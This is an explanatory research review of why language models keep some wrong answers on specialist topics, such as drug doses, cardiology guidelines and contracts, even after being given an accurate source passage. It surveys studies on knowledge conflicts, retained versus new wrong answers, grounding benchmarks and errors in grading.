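# Why language models keep some specialist errors after being shown the source text

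## What does it mean for an error to survive its source?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. People use these models to answer technical questions in medicine, law and engineering, and some of the answers are wrong. A common remedy is to supply the relevant source text with the question, which removes many errors but not all of them. A model can receive the sentence that settles a question and still give the wrong answer, often in the same tone as a right one.

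### Memory and context

Parametric memory is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights. Training adjusts these billions of numbers until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text, and the weights come to store many facts in the process. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) give a simple example in *Memory vs. Context?*: after the words "The capital of Hungary is", a model will probably produce "Budapest", even with no source text to look it up in.

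The context is the text given to the model when it answers, including the question and any source passages. It can supply facts that changed after training ended. For example, Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain, so a model whose training ended before that match has outdated information about the champions. Adding one sentence about the final to the context gives the model the new fact without changing its weights.

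Grounding means giving the model source text and asking it to answer from that text. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system picks the passages. It typically cuts a document collection into chunks, scores each chunk against the question, and pastes the best few into the context. With or without retrieval, the model still draws on what it learned in training, because it computes every token from its weights and the whole context together. A passage can therefore raise the probability of one answer while training still favours another.

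A disagreement between a model's memory and the text in its context is called a knowledge conflict. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a source, the model answered 20 mg. When given a reference page that listed 30 mg, it switched to 30 mg. When the researchers changed the figure on the page to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. The term also covers passages that contradict each other. Some researchers extend it to contradictions within the model's memory, which *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) traces to conflicting versions of a fact in the training data.

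### Ruling out the other explanations

A residual error is one that remains after the model has received a gold passage, which is a passage that testers know contains the correct answer. Calling an error residual therefore rules out several more ordinary faults.

A model may give a wrong answer because the search failed to retrieve the passage it needed, and that is not a residual error. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report anyone who uses the Trademarks without permission. When asked whether that duty covers a lookalike name missing from the exhibit, a model that sees only the reporting clause gives an answer that can fit the clause but is wrong under the contract. The same model answers correctly once it sees the definition.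 In Wu and Xiao's tests on such contracts, searches retrieved the relevant definition only 29% to 44% of the time.

A passage may also be on the right topic without containing the answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if the passage added that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. On 115 deliberately hard cases, checking whether the right answer's words appeared in the passage matched human labels 81% of the time, while a model applying the full definition matched them 93% of the time.

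The passage must also be right, because a context can be sufficient in Joren and colleagues' sense and still support a false answer. Much of the research on knowledge conflicts deliberately uses false passages. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, reproduce one from earlier work that puts the fashion designer Mary Quant at the gates of heaven in place of Saint Peter. A model that answers Saint Peter from memory has made no error. What counts as right also depends on the edition. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited 606 claims that an automatic check had flagged as contradicting European heart guidelines, and found that 37 of them followed a different edition.

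Finally, the answer key may be wrong. Models drafted most of Wu and Xiao's questions and keys. When one of the two researchers worked through 27 questions without seeing the keys, 14 were invalid or poorly supported by the source. Most of the 27 were chosen because checking models had already disputed them, so the general rate is surely lower, but some apparent residual errors will be errors in the key.

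### Retained answers and third answers

To sort the remaining errors, Kortukov and colleagues first ask the model each question without a passage and record its answer. They discard the questions it gets right and those where its answer does not contradict the passage. Then they ask the rest again with a real, accurate passage in the context. For example, when asked what disease Nikola Tesla caught in 1873, the model answers malaria from memory, while the passage gives cholera.

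The model's answer from memory is $a_p$, its answer with the passage is $a_c$, and the correct answer is $a^*$. If $a_c$ means the same as $a^*$, the passage has corrected the model. If $a_c$ is wrong and $a_c = a_p$, the model has given a retained answer, as when it answers malaria both times. If $a_c$ is wrong and $a_c \neq a_p$, it has given a third answer, such as typhoid.

Kortukov and colleagues count an answer as retained only if it is an exact match, so the same wrong answer in slightly different words goes in the other category. Their method probably undercounts retained answers a little.

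### An invented example

The following guideline sentence, the drug in it and all the answers are invented. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

> In adults with chronic kidney disease, start tarvolin when haemoglobin falls below 95 g/L, except in patients on dialysis, who should start below 105 g/L.

Suppose we ask the model below what haemoglobin level an adult on dialysis should start tarvolin. Without the source sentence, it answers 100 g/L, perhaps because an older edition used that figure.

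| Answer with the sentence in the context | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| "Below 105 g/L." | Correct answer |
| "Below 100 g/L." | Retained answer |
| "Below 110 g/L." | Third answer |
| "The guideline recommends starting 'when haemoglobin falls below 95 g/L', so this patient should start below 95 g/L." | Accurate quotation, wrong patient group |

The last answer quotes the guideline accurately, and its number appears there, but that number applies to patients who are not on dialysis. This is an error of scope, meaning the population, time, version and conditions to which a claim applies. A test that only compared the quotation with the guideline would not detect it.

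Under the sorting rule, this is a third answer because 95 is neither the model's earlier answer of 100 nor the 105 that the sentence gives for dialysis. If the model's earlier answer had been 95, the same misreading would count as a retained answer. The labels describe the model's output, and explaining that output requires further experiments.

Real mistakes look much like these. In a study by Masimov and colleagues, a physician confirmed 59 distinct errors in a model's answers about heart guidelines. Of these, 25 involved a wrong number and six applied a correct statement to the wrong population. Others strengthened "should be considered" to "is recommended". The model had no guideline text in its context when it answered, so these errors illustrate the kinds of mistakes models make on specialist topics but don't measure how many survive the source.

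### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer is faithful if it agrees with the supplied text, whether or not that text is true, and factual if it agrees with the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an unfaithful summary, which claims that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the source article reported that the regulator approved it in 2019.

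The two standards, faithfulness to the source and correctness, can conflict. Suppose a misprint in the invented guideline had turned 105 into 150. A model that answered 150 would be faithful to the page but wrong. A patient would be better off with a model that ignored the page and correctly answered 105 from memory.

Because a gold passage is accurate, the faithfulness and factuality standards agree on the central point, and an error that remains there fails both. The standards can still differ on additions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) describes an answer that gets the main point right and adds a true detail the reference does not mention. The field usually calls false or unsupported output a hallucination, and this answer counts as one under a strict faithfulness rule but not under a factuality rule. Two studies can therefore report different error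 rates for identical answers.

### What "confident" can mean

People who say that a model was confidently wrong may mean any of three things.

When people call a model confident, they most often mean that its wording is assertive, without phrases like "probably" or "it may be". This is the only kind of confidence a reader sees directly, but it is weak evidence because the wording may come from the instructions. Masimov and colleagues told their model not to hedge, reasoning that errors in hedged language can get past a check. Asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage does not help much. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that self-reported confidence does not reliably separate correct answers from hallucinated ones across recent model families.

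Researchers often call an answer confident when its tokens have high probability. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probabilities of the tokens in an answer can be combined into a score for the whole answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) take the geometric mean, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$, so that long answers do not score lower merely because they are long. They then held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that token probability was the best-calibrated signal on multiple-choice questions, meaning that it came closest to the models' actual accuracy. But when models wrote answers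 in their own words, it reflected the fluency of the text more than confidence in the claim.

The remaining sense is repetition, where the model gives the same answer on every run and under every rewording. Wu and Xiao call a wrong answer of this kind a stable error. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of their 761 invented-vocabulary questions wrong when they withheld the definitions, and on 93 of those, ten further attempts all produced the same wrong answer. Rewording is a harder test than asking again. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave two older Llama models a question about treating a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. Both wrongly chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one model's choice varied, while the other kept choosing tetracycline. They also found that rewording a question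 can change which documents a search returns, so a test for residual errors has to hold the passage fixed.

None of these is a reliable substitute for the others or for correctness. On questions about redefined common words, Wu and Xiao measured how often a wrong answer got a higher doubt score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. Disagreement across ten samples scored 0.557 and stated confidence scored 0.463. Supplying definitions may improve these scores. For Jev, a model built to report its own confidence, the equivalent figure on contract questions rose from 0.636 to 0.868 with definitions, but the definitions also changed which questions it got wrong, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

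A model can be highly certain of a wrong answer even if it has learned the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents such cases. *HACK* (2025) found that high-certainty cases made up 9% to 43% of the errors models made despite having the correct knowledge, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. Because that range is so wide, a claim that a model was confident means little without the measure used.

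### The puzzle

Models have weaker memories of facts that appear rarely in their training text, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that includes niche expertise in this category. A weak memory should be easy to correct, and several experiments suggest that it is. In ClashEval, models adopted the figure in the document more readily when their first answer had a lower probability.

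Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found the same tendency in newer models. He put each model's own answer into the conversation and then presented a document that contradicted it. Llama 4 Maverick followed the document about 85% of the time when the subject was obscure and 54% when it was famous, and the other four models also followed it more often for obscure subjects. Because his documents were false, the experiment measures how often models defer to a text, not how often they correct a mistake. Fouilhé and colleagues saw the pattern in only 17 of 31 models and found no trace of it in the largest one they tested.

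Specialist errors persist even after a model receives a gold passage, which is surprising if passages correct obscure facts more easily. In Wu and Xiao's contract questions, about half of GPT-5.6-terra's initial errors remained after it received the definitions, though faulty questions and incomplete definitions account for an unknown share of these. Rarity also doesn't predict where models go wrong in the first place. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 44% of the questions about common words with a new meaning, but only 25% of those about made-up words, which are far rarer. An obscure specialist claim can still consist of familiar words, each with strong associations from training.

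## How often does a wrong answer survive the right passage?

When researchers gave language models from 2023 and 2024 an accurate passage, the models usually repeated their earlier wrong answer in only a few per cent of cases. They more often gave a different wrong answer, in 4% to 36% of cases depending on the model and the questions. The first published estimates of how often models keep their wrong answers were far higher, and much of the drop comes from a change in what researchers measured.

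### Swapping names in the passage

The high estimates came from passages that researchers had made false on purpose. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) started with questions that a model answered correctly from a passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with another name, date or number and asked again. In one passage, the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. The researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan", and the model still answered "Germany".

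The main model in these tests was T5, an early text-generating model that needed further training on a set of questions before it could do the task. After training on Natural Questions, a general-knowledge set, it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, it did so up to 75% of the time. To compare models, Longpre and colleagues used a memorization ratio:

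$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

The ratio is $p_o/(p_o + p_s)$, where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ is the share of swapped-in answers. It excludes answers that match neither, so a model can have a low ratio and still read the passage badly. On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% in a 60-million-parameter T5 model to at least 50% in an 11-billion-parameter one, which suggested that larger models would be worse.

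Much of this came from memorizing the training questions. The ratio was 27.1% on test questions whose answers had also appeared in training and 1.5% on questions with new answers. T5 also relied on memory more when its training passages often lacked the answer, and less when it trained on gold passages. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reported ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two question sets for a model trained on several passages per question.

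These figures don't measure how often errors remain, because a model that keeps answering "Germany" despite the altered passage is correct about the world. The altered passages were also somewhat harder to read. When the researchers graded a sample themselves, they could identify the swapped-in answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% for the original answer in the original passages.

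### Correcting real mistakes with real passages

Kortukov and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right. They ran the three-stage procedure described earlier (answers from memory, a filter for real conflicts, then answers with the passage) on six public question sets. For the filter, one small model removed answers that meant the same as the correct answer, and another removed answers that the passage did not contradict, such as those that were just too broad.

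For Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, this left 6,916 real conflicts out of 12,836 questions from the Natural Questions set. The averages over all six sets were as follows.

| Model | Corrected | Retained answer | Third answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 77.0% | 1.6% | 21.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.4% | 2.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.6% | 3.5% | 15.9% |

The three open models in the main experiments kept between 0.1% and 6.2% of their wrong answers on each question set. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which appears only in an appendix, kept 12.0% on TriviaQA.

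### When the wrong answer is also on the page

Kortukov and colleagues noticed that many of the retained wrong answers also appeared in the passage. For a question about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model's wrong answer from memory was Beyoncé, whom the passage names as a special guest, with Coldplay as the headliner. For Llama 2 7B, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 32% to 88% of retained cases, depending on the question set, but in only 5% to 28% of all conflicts. Having the wrong answer in the passage raised the chance that the model would retain it by 4 to 11 percentage points, and by 21 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA.

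This may simply be because a passage naming two performers is harder for any reader. To test this, the researchers edited the passages, in one experiment blanking out every occurrence of the first token of the model's wrong answer. Retention fell by at most 1.8 percentage points in the three open models and by at most 2.9 in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the rates were already low, even a small drop can be proportionally large. Mixtral's rate on Natural Questions, for example, fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. But the share of correct answers mostly stayed level or fell slightly. Models that stopped giving the old wrong answer tended to give a new one, so the old answer's presence in the passage was not the only obstacle to a correct one.

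In the opposite experiment, the researchers added the model's own wrong answer after the passage, labelled "Unrelated text". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Llama 2 7B's retention rose from 0.4% to 12.0%, and its correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Mixtral's retention on the same set rose only from 0.1% to 2.8%. Kortukov and colleagues call the effect parametric bias. A further run that added a wrong answer the model had never given would strengthen the case, since any plausible name might cause some of the effect.

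Real documents can contain the model's wrong answer as well as the correct one. Kortukov and colleagues took questions whose answers change over time and searched each source web page for the answer the model had given from memory. They found it on 23% to 33% of the pages, and 44% to 62% of the answers they found were incorrect. A guideline that explains its own revision can also contain both answers. If the invented tarvolin guideline added that "the previous edition used 100 g/L", the model's old answer would appear right beside the correct one.

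### ClashEval and drug doses

Wu and colleagues tested six models on ClashEval, a set of 1,294 questions, some of them specialist, in six domains: drug doses, sports records, news, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. The drug questions come from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers from the source pages, and the researchers gave the models accurate and altered versions of each page.

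The olanzapine question described earlier is one of these. GPT-4o kept its answer of 20 mg when the page was altered to say 12 mg or 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the page said that. Only the result with the accurate page is relevant to residual errors, and with that page the model corrected its answer to 30 mg.

The measure that matters here is prior bias, which Wu and colleagues define as a conditional probability:

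$$\text{prior bias} = \Pr[\,r(q \mid c) \text{ is wrong} \mid c \text{ is right and } r(q) \text{ is wrong}\,]$$

In this formula, $q$ is the question, $c$ is the page, $r(q)$ is the answer from memory and $r(q \mid c)$ is the answer with the page. As written, the formula counts every wrong answer, including those that match neither the page nor the answer from memory. Wu and colleagues' verbal explanation covers only cases where the model repeats its answer from memory. They also counted these two kinds of wrong answer separately for questions where the page was right and the memory was wrong.

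| Model | Followed the page | Retained answer | Third answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 5.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 4.1% | 16.6% |

Elsewhere in the same work, prior bias is only 2.1% to 3.7%, almost exactly half the retention rates above. It is lower because its denominator is made up equally of cases where the page is right and cases where only the model's memory is right. The 2.1% figure therefore understates by half the chance that a model keeps its mistake after seeing an accurate page.

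Third answers outnumber retained ones for five of the six models. For the strongest models, the margin is small and the statistical error ranges overlap, so ClashEval supports a weaker version of Kortukov and colleagues' finding.

Questions about drug doses were much harder than those in most other domains. With the correct page in the context, GPT-4o got 99.0% of date questions right but only 86.3% of drug questions, and Llama 3 got 59.8% of drug questions right. These figures cover all the questions in a domain, including those the model could already answer from memory. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents, Claude Opus's accuracy on drug questions fell from 82.7% to 71.9%, and its share of third answers across all domains rose from 5.7% to 15.5%.

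ClashEval also measured the opposite mistake, where the model's memory is right and the page is wrong. In these cases, GPT-4o followed the page 60.8% of the time. Wu and colleagues tried to reduce this by taking the model's answers with and without the page, ranking each one's probability against other answers of its kind, and using the one that ranked higher. This preserved more correct memories and raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also preserved more wrong ones, and prior bias on the pooled measure rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

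### Why the estimates fell

Between 2021 and 2024, studies began using accurate, coherent passages and testing cases where the model remembered a wrong answer, while the models and the grading also improved. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Coherence probably matters, since Kortukov and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues in which models accepted false passages more readily when the text looked realistic.

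Better models cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o still doesn't follow some false passages. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) pairs school science questions with passages written to support a false answer, for example that a tree branch floats because wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly with no passage. When it was given the false passages and told to use only the information provided, it gave the answer the passage supported 47.5% of the time. In ClashEval, the same model kept a wrong answer in 4.1% of cases when the page was accurate. A passage is far less likely to change the model's answer when it makes a strange claim that contradicts a well-known fact than when it corrects an ordinary mistake like those in ClashEval. The 2021 tests were closer to those in *FaithEval*.

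### Newer benchmarks

FaithEval also reports scores for unaltered passages, which contain the answer. Averaged over ten question sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90% and GPT-4o scored 85%. Warning the models that the passages might conflict lowered these scores to 85% and 83%, although the passages did not conflict. We can't tell how many of the errors the models retained without knowing their answers before they saw the passages.

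Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models a claim with its gold evidence and asked whether the evidence supported or refuted it. The models were right 61% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. On HOVER, the hardest of the three claim sets, the evidence raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 64% to 65%. Irrelevant text around the evidence generally lowered accuracy, sometimes drastically. Qwen2.5-7B scored 79% on climate claims with the evidence alone, but 33% to 44% when the evidence sat four-fifths of the way through a text padded with an encyclopaedia article about llamas. With only two possible verdicts, a model that is wrong before and after seeing the evidence must have given the same verdict twice, so this design can't detect a model switching from one wrong answer to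 another.

FACTS Grounding is the best-known test of grounding in whole documents. It has 1,719 examples with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Each model must write a long answer using only the document. An answer passes only if other models judge that it addresses the request and that the document supports every claim that needs support. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test, the top score was 83.6%.

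*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts but replaced the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro under the original judges. Newer models were not reliably better. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory but 5 points lower on grounding, where GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, about 20 points below GPT-5.

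A long answer fails the test if even one sentence is unsupported, including a true one, so the 30% figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 misreads 30% of documents. The prompts also avoid expert knowledge and mathematical reasoning, so they leave out much of what makes specialist text hard. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports a grounded hallucination rate of 1.4% for GPT-5, from a test by the company Vectara. The two tests use different documents, tasks and judges, and the gap between their results is a good reason not to quote either as the rate at which models make errors with a source.

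System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly don't measure how often a wrong answer survives the right passage. For GPT-5's thinking version, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of claims were incorrect and 4.8% of responses contained a major incorrect claim. The model could search the web, but nobody had checked that the pages it found contained the answer. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* reports rates for answers from memory, which range from under 1% to 37.7% depending on the model and the question set.

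Later reports have the same limitation. AIgazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on prompts in medicine, law and finance. The subjects are relevant, but the figure is a relative reduction and does not compare answers before and after a gold passage. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tests factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations, which is useful if "input hallucinations" means errors about the supplied material. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention grounding among the seven most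 important safety points it opens with.

| Test | Gold passage? | Separates retained from third answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kortukov and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues, accurate pages | Yes | Yes |
| Ming and colleagues, unaltered passages | Yes | No |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Cheng and colleagues, grounding | Yes, a whole document | No |
| Longpre and colleagues | No, a false passage | Yes, but the retained answer is true |
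| OpenAI, browsing on | Not guaranteed | No |
| OpenAI, browsing off | No passage | No |

Wu and Xiao's figure of about half for GPT-5.6-terra on contract questions is still the closest thing to a residual error rate for models from 2026. That is well above the two 2024 studies' averages of 10% to 23%, but the contract questions are harder and, as noted earlier, some are faulty.

### Errors in the grading

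Every figure above partly reflects errors in grading. Cheng and colleagues compared their two judges with human ratings of 320 long answers, 68 of which people had marked as ungrounded. The precision and recall they report imply that the GPT-5 judge flagged 115 answers as ungrounded, but people had marked only 46 of those. The Gemini 2.5 Flash judge flagged 75, of which people had marked 33. Averaged over the two judges, this sample would score about 70% for grounding, compared with 79% under the human ratings.

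Short answers are easier to grade, but a crude method can still heavily distort the result. Exact matching marks an answer wrong unless it has the same wording as the key, so it rejects "three" if the key is "3", and "50–140 cm" if the key is "0.5–1.4 m". Kortukov and colleagues reran Llama 2 7B with exact matching and without their filter for real conflicts. On Natural Questions, retained answers rose from 1.4% to 7.3% and third answers from 19.0% to 53.4%. The retained share rose because a model that is right both times, but in different words from the key, is counted as keeping a mistake.

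Exact matching between a model's two answers undercounts retention. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the original answer was "the Houston Astros" and the model answered "the astros" after the swap. They counted that as neither the original answer nor the substitute.

A wrong answer key can similarly distort the results. If the key is wrong and a model gives the same correct answer with and without the passage, the result looks like a retained error. If the model changes to the correct answer after reading the passage, the result looks like a third answer. This problem may grow as models improve, because filtering out the questions a model gets right leaves a larger share of faulty ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 12.0% retention on TriviaQA comes from 766 of 7,785 questions, and the model may have been right all along on some of those.

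To see what third answers consist of, Kortukov and colleagues read 100 of Mixtral's on Natural Questions. They found that 23 were actually correct, including 13 where the key was wrong, and 42 had the wrong format. In three cases the passage was illegible or insufficient. That leaves 34 clear failures to get the answer out of the passage: 13 took the wrong item from it, 12 misread a table, five wrongly claimed that the answer was missing and four gave something that was not in the text. (The categories add up to 102, so there is a small slip or overlap somewhere.)

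Mixtral gave third answers in 21.4% of these conflicts. If only 34% of those answers were real extraction failures, the extraction failure rate would fall to about 7%, still roughly four times the model's 1.7% retention rate. The sample is small and covers one model on one question set. ClashEval required answers to be a number, a year or a name, which left less room for formatting errors, and the rates of the two kinds of mistake were closer. Retention was still less common than failure to extract the answer in nearly every comparison.

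## Which specialist claims are most affected?

Wrong numbers and misstated recommendations account for most of the specialist errors that researchers have sorted by hand. In the most detailed audit, 42% of the confirmed errors in a model's answers about heart disease involved a number, and another 37% involved the strength, direction or grade of a recommendation. Tests in finance, law and drug information have found related mistakes, such as a figure from the wrong year or a rule that had since been replaced. Most of these tests did not ensure that the model was given a passage containing the correct answer, and few counted how many claims of each type the model made, so they are better evidence of the kinds of errors models make than of how often each kind occurs.

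### The heart guideline audit

Masimov and colleagues prepared 160 questions for the audit, based on four European Society of Cardiology guidelines. Half concern the 2025 guideline on heart valve disease, which is the newest and has the most thresholds. The rest cover atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), diseases of the heart muscle, and prevention. In total, 100 questions describe a patient from a published case report and ask how the guideline applies, and the other 60 ask for a fact. A practising physician, one of the study's three authors, approved every question and corrected 40.

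Each run had five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote an answer of six or seven sentences from memory.
2. GPT-4.1-mini split the answer into single claims.
3. A search picked five guideline passages for each claim about the guideline.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as the checker, marked each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims and the check began again, up to three times.

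The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines, which differed in how finely they divided the text and whether they limited the search to the relevant guideline or section. They ran each method three times on each of the 160 questions, for a total of 1,920 runs.

The checker refuted 606 claims on the first check. The researchers compared all of them with the guidelines by hand and found that only 284, fewer than half, were real errors. In 235 cases the claim was right and the checker was wrong. Another 50 claims were correct according to some other source and did not directly contradict the guidelines, and 37 followed a different edition.

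Many of the 284 were repeats, partly because all four searches covered the same answers. Merging the repeats left 59 distinct errors in 39 of the questions, and the physician confirmed each error.

| Type of error | Errors | Share | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numeric threshold | 25 | 42.4% | A wrong cut-off, dose or boundary |
| Strength or logic | 14 | 23.7% | Advice that is too strong, too weak or reversed |
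| Class or evidence level | 8 | 13.6% | The wrong official grade |
| Population scope | 6 | 10.2% | A correct statement about the wrong group of patients |
| Fabricated attribution | 6 | 10.2% | A reference to a part of the guideline that does not contain the claim |

European heart guidelines give the strength of their advice both in words and as a class. "Is recommended" goes with Class I, and "should be considered" with Class IIa. A separate letter grades the evidence. A model can get the strength wrong in the wording or in the label. These two kinds of error make up 22 of the 59, almost as many as the errors in numbers.

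Most of the errors were near misses. Masimov and colleagues suggest that the model gave a value from an older edition, a neighbouring threshold or a similar group of patients, but they did not test this explanation.

The design probably increased the share of errors in the profile that involve numbers and grades. GPT-5.4 was prompted to be specific about thresholds, classes and criteria, so the answers contained many of them. The profile includes only errors the checker flagged, so any type of error the checker tends to miss will look rarer than it is.

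### What got past the checker

To estimate how much the checker missed, the physician reviewed 100 claims that it had accepted, without seeing any model's verdict. Five were wrong:

- Two answers gave 175 beats per minute as the threshold for an episode of fast atrial rhythm, where the guideline gives 170.
- One left 130 mmHg out of the target range for systolic blood pressure, although the guideline includes it.
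- One raised a Class IIa recommendation to Class I.
- One made the criteria for low-risk exercise too broad and added genotypes to them.

The sample deliberately included 11 claims that a second model had disputed. Three of those were wrong, compared with two of the 89 that the researchers drew at random from the rest. After adjusting for this sampling method, they estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (95% confidence interval: 0.7% to 6.7%).

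The researchers' estimate implies that about 450 of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted were wrong, which is more than the 284 real errors it caught. The interval runs from 95 to 963 missed errors, so the checker may have caught anywhere from less than a quarter to about three-quarters of the errors.

Repeating the process found more errors. With any one search method, a single run flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 errors on average, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%. Masimov and colleagues treat this as a sign of how much a single check misses. But each run appears to have started from a newly written answer, so some errors flagged in one run may not have been in the answers checked in the others.

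The second model was GPT-5.4, which is stronger than the checker but had also written the answers. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors. It also refuted 113 of the 235 correct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted, so using it as a second check would have left about half of those false alarms in place.

### What rewriting did

Rewriting fully corrected 38 of the 59 confirmed errors and turned eight into weaker claims that were easier to defend. Six remained unresolved, four became different errors, one stayed the same, and the results for two varied between runs.

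Rewriting also made some correct claims wrong. The checker had mistakenly marked 75 distinct correct claims as refuted, and 15 of these became wrong after GPT-5.4 was prompted to fix every refuted claim.

The checker still refuted 76 claims in the final answers, of which 49 were real errors and 27 were correct. Rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%). The 49 errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, which Masimov and colleagues report as an error rate of 1.7%.

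The 1.7% figure is too low because it leaves out errors that the checker accepted. The blind review suggests there were about 450 of these, or roughly one for every four answers. The reviewed claims came from the first check, so later rewriting may have removed a few of these errors, but GPT-5.4 was instructed in the prompt to change only the refuted claims.

### With the guideline in the context

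The audit does not measure errors that remain after a model is shown the source text, because GPT-5.4 wrote its first answer from memory. The researchers used the guideline only to check and rewrite that answer, and the rewriting prompt passed on the checker's one-sentence reason for each objection, which is much less information than the passage itself. The 38 corrections therefore don't show how often GPT-5.4 would have corrected itself after reading the guideline.

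In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same retrieved sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions. The models had to follow each clinical claim with a word-for-word quotation, and another model judged whether the quotation supported the whole claim.

Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them, compared with 75.6% for GPT-5.4. The claims without full support were not necessarily wrong. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of the claim, and when the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of claims with full support rose to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4.

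The gap mostly came from quoting too little. About 15% of claims for Claude Opus 5 and 7% for GPT-5.4 still lacked full support. These figures are a rough upper limit on how many claims contradicted the guideline, since some may be true but need several passages or outside knowledge to support them.

### Company accounts

The clearest evidence about numbers comes from finance, where a test can distinguish failing to find the right line from failing to read it. *Show Your Work* (2026) tested ten small open models on company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The models had to back each answer with a quotation that a program could check against the filing.

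Accuracy depended heavily on the type of question:

| What the question asked about | Accuracy, all ten models |
| --- | --- |
| Current period in the main statements | 79.2% |
| Units and per-share figures | 50.5% |
| Parts of the business (segments) | 46.0% |
| Numbers in running text | 41.4% |

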